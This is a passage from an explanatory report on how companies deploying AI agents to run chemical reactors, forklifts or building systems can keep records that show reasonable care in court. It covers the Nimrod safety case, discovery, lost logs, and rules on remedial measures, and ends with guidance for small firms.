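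*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

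Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Ministry of Defence outsourced the whole Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few of them knew that the document existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

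A chemical company could easily repeat this by letting its integrator write the safety case, never showing it to the operators, and relaxing because the agent has run for a year without trouble. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he would call them "risk cases", have the organisation write them itself, and give operators and maintenance staff a major role. He also cites safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning that companies often lack someone skilled enough to challenge the argument. The company could assign one engineer to argue that the agent is unsafe, and keep the engineer's objections on file. Those objections would be evidence in court that the company had looked for reasons to stop as well as reasons to continue.

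### Strong and weak evidence

A record is strong evidence of care if a careless company would have trouble producing it. Suppose 90% of careful companies could obtain a certificate, but so could 75% of careless ones. A juror who initially thought a company was as likely to be careful as careless would put the chance that it was careful at only 55% after learning it was certified. If 90% of careful companies but only 10% of careless ones could pass a surprise drill on the night shift, a pass would raise the juror's estimate to 90%.

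An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is fairly weak evidence of reasonable care. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, including its objectives and controls. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that a developer's documented compliance with such a standard creates "a strong presumption of reasonableness", though not a conclusive one. That is too generous for a deployer, since US courts generally treat compliance as evidence rather than as a presumption. An auditor could also certify a company's AI management without looking at the reactor's trip valve. The auditor's working notes might be stronger evidence than the certificate, particularly if the auditor picked ten prompt changes at random and found a proper review for each.

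A supplier's benchmark score mainly helps explain why the company chose one model over another, because the benchmark usually involves different tasks and tools from the company's own and no limit checker. The score can also help the other side. If the supplier advertises 99% accuracy and the agent makes 200 changes a day, the scaffolder's lawyer can tell the jury that the company expected two mistakes a day.

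A supervisor's name on a rota is very weak evidence of reasonable care unless the company can also show how often that person refused requests and how many fake dangerous requests they caught when the plant tested them.

| What the company wants to show | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The trip works | The installer's certificate from 2019 | Last month's proof test, with the valve's closing time |
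| The agent suits this reactor | A benchmark score | Results for this version and prompt, failures included |
| People can stop the agent | A supervisor's job description | The time a night operator took in a surprise drill |
| The company learns from mistakes | A safety policy | A blocked command that engineers traced to a prompt and corrected within a week |

A deployer's records are often more believable when they include failures. An expert who sees forty proof tests in a row without a fault may doubt that they were done properly.

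### What the other side can see

A deployer can't show the court only the documents that help its case. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. In England, parties usually have to disclose documents that harm their case as well as those that help it. The EU's new product liability directive has its own disclosure rules.

Confidentiality between lawyers and clients protects less than managers may expect. In *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1980), the widow of a man killed in a train collision asked for the railway's internal report on the accident, which the railway had marked as information for its solicitor. The House of Lords ordered the railway to hand it over because the railway had wanted to prevent another collision just as much as to prepare for a lawsuit, and the report would have been protected only if the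 lawsuit had been its dominant purpose.

Internal estimates of risk can prove that a company knew about a danger. Mukherjee and Chang mention the Ford Pinto case and *Toole v. Baxter Healthcare* (2000), in which a manufacturer's own study of breast implants was admissible to show that it had notice of the risks. They would also treat a warning or risk score that an AI system logged before causing harm as evidence of what a reasonable company with the same system would have foreseen. They view a company whose system logged a warning less favourably than the owners of the tugs without radios, who had no such warning.

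The argument is mainly about developers, but it also applies to a deployer that holds the log. Suppose the agent noted before the fatal change that the cooling might be inadequate, and nobody read the note. The jury would certainly hear about it. The company might reply that the agent attached similar, meaningless warnings to 20 changes a day. This would be a good answer if engineers had checked a few hundred of the warnings and found that they didn't predict trouble, but a poor one if nobody had ever checked.

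Mukherjee and Chang would also use a system's goal as evidence of what the people behind it wanted. Much of the reactor agent's goal is in its prompt. A prompt that tells the agent to save as much steam as possible, and mentions temperature limits only in its last line, would look bad in court even if the limit checker enforced those limits.

### Lost logs

In June 2006, a train in a yard in Lyons, New York, injured a woman when it moved while she was climbing under a railcar. She said it had given no warning. The locomotive's event recorder would have shown whether the driver had used the horn or bell. *Moody v. CSX Transportation* (2017) describes how a railway employee downloaded the data within hours but apparently sent the wrong file to the company's archive. His laptop later crashed, and the railway could not produce the data. Nobody checked the archive for four years, even though the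 woman had sued.

Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a US federal court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. If a company was merely careless, the court can only repair the disadvantage the loss caused. In *Moody v. CSX*, the railway blamed human error for the loss. The judge called its failure to check the files "unfathomable" and allowed the presumption against it, but refused to throw out its defence.

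Yao's proposal to hold missing logs against the company that controlled them goes further than this rule because it doesn't require intent. The rule also covers only records that a company lost, not records it never made. A plant could avoid the rule by logging nothing, but it would then have no evidence that the agent behaved properly, and the missing log would itself suggest carelessness, since official guidance now recommends keeping one.

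After an accident, the company should copy the logs and check that the copies are readable. It should also ask the developer in writing to keep its own records and the model version that was running, because a hosted model may disappear within months, long before anyone appoints an expert.

### Repairs after the accident

The company will want to make the reactor safer at once, but may worry that doing so will look like an admission of fault. If it tightens the agent's limits after the runaway, Rule 407 in the US Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024) bars the scaffolder from using the change to prove negligence or a defective design. But if the company claims that tighter limits were impossible, the scaffolder can use the change to prove that they were feasible.

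According to vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, the rule covers new safety devices, changed company rules and the dismissal of an employee, but generally not accident reviews or studies. The jury might therefore read the engineers' report on why the old limits were too wide but not hear that the company changed them.

The federal rule on subsequent remedial measures, which North Dakota follows, does not exclude evidence of repairs made before the injury, as the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) notes. Suppose the agent nearly causes an accident at one of a company's two similar reactors in March, and engineers tighten its limits there in April. If the second reactor runs away in June with the old limits and injures a scaffolder, he can show the jury the April repair. The company should make the same repair at every similar reactor, or write down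 why one doesn't need it.

English courts have no equivalent of Rule 407, but they don't treat a later improvement as an admission of negligence. In *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Railway* (1869), the judge rejected the idea that people must have been foolish before because they have since become wiser.

### Whether records create liability

Some managers conclude, with some reason, that they should write less down, because written records can hurt a company in court. If a hazard analysis made 30 recommendations and 12 are still open, an injured person's lawyer can ask why each of the 12 wasn't completed. A company that never did the analysis wouldn't face those questions. A jury may also punish a company more for frankly estimating deaths and dollars than for being ignorant of the risk.

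US courts have mostly declined to shield safety reviews from disclosure in lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee meetings from before his accident. The appeal court refused to protect them, reasoning that companies would keep holding such reviews anyway because they have good reasons to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

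The company running the reactor would still be worse off keeping no records. Ignorance is a poor defence for an expert, and OSHA's process safety rule requires the plants it covers to keep many of these records anyway. The scaffolder can also demand the developer's and integrator's emails and logs, and without a file the company would have no documents of its own to put them in context.

An open recommendation is dangerous mainly when nobody has decided what to do about it. The company can rank the 30 by risk, do the urgent ones first, and record a reason and a date for each of the others. A lawyer can defend an entry such as "Replace the valve at the June shutdown, and test it monthly until then." Staff should also avoid guessing in writing. An engineer who suspects that the agent ignores a sensor should describe what happened and ask for a test, not write that the agent is "a disaster waiting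 to happen."

This solves only part of the problem. If two companies have identical accidents, the one that investigated more thoroughly may well pay more, but it should have fewer accidents overall.

### What differs in the warehouse

The forklift file needs more evidence about the site. The company needs a map of approved routes with measured clearances in place of a drawing of the trip. It also needs to test each truck's scanner regularly by putting an object in front of it. Pallets move every day, so a map from January is weak evidence of an aisle's clearance in June unless somebody has checked it since. Dated photographs from a weekly walk around the building would help.

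The records also disappear faster. In *Cox v. Swift Transportation*, a trucking company lost the data in a truck's electronic control module because someone restarted and drove the truck after an accident, which overwrote the data. A warehouse under pressure to clear an aisle could lose a forklift's data the same way within minutes. The supervisor should take the forklift out of service until someone has copied its data, and save the camera footage before the system records over it.

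In the US, the company is more likely to need its evidence of reasonable care against a delivery driver, a regulator, or a forklift supplier it has agreed to indemnify than against its own order pickers, who usually can't sue it.

### A two-page file for a small firm

A small firm with a low-hazard process doesn't need eleven sets of documents. Haddon-Cave recommends that a risk case be proportionate and "document-lite". The Hand formula also supports proportionality. If an agent's worst plausible mistake is $20,000 of spoiled stock once in ten years, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, and a $30,000 consultant's report isn't worth buying.

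A furniture workshop with 20 employees might let an agent run its heating, humidity and hot water. In two pages, the owner could list what the agent can change, the worst that each change could do, who can switch the agent off, and which version is running. The supplier's software can keep the log, as long as the owner knows how to export it. The owner would also note anything odd that happens, and reread the pages when the supplier changes the model.

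The owner should put the most effort into checking that the hazard is low. Warped timber hurts nobody, but an agent that saves energy by storing hot water at 45 °C could allow the growth of Legionella bacteria, which can kill people. British safety guidance recommends storing hot water at 60 °C or above. The owner can remove this danger in five minutes by ending the agent's control of the hot water, and should record the date of the change.
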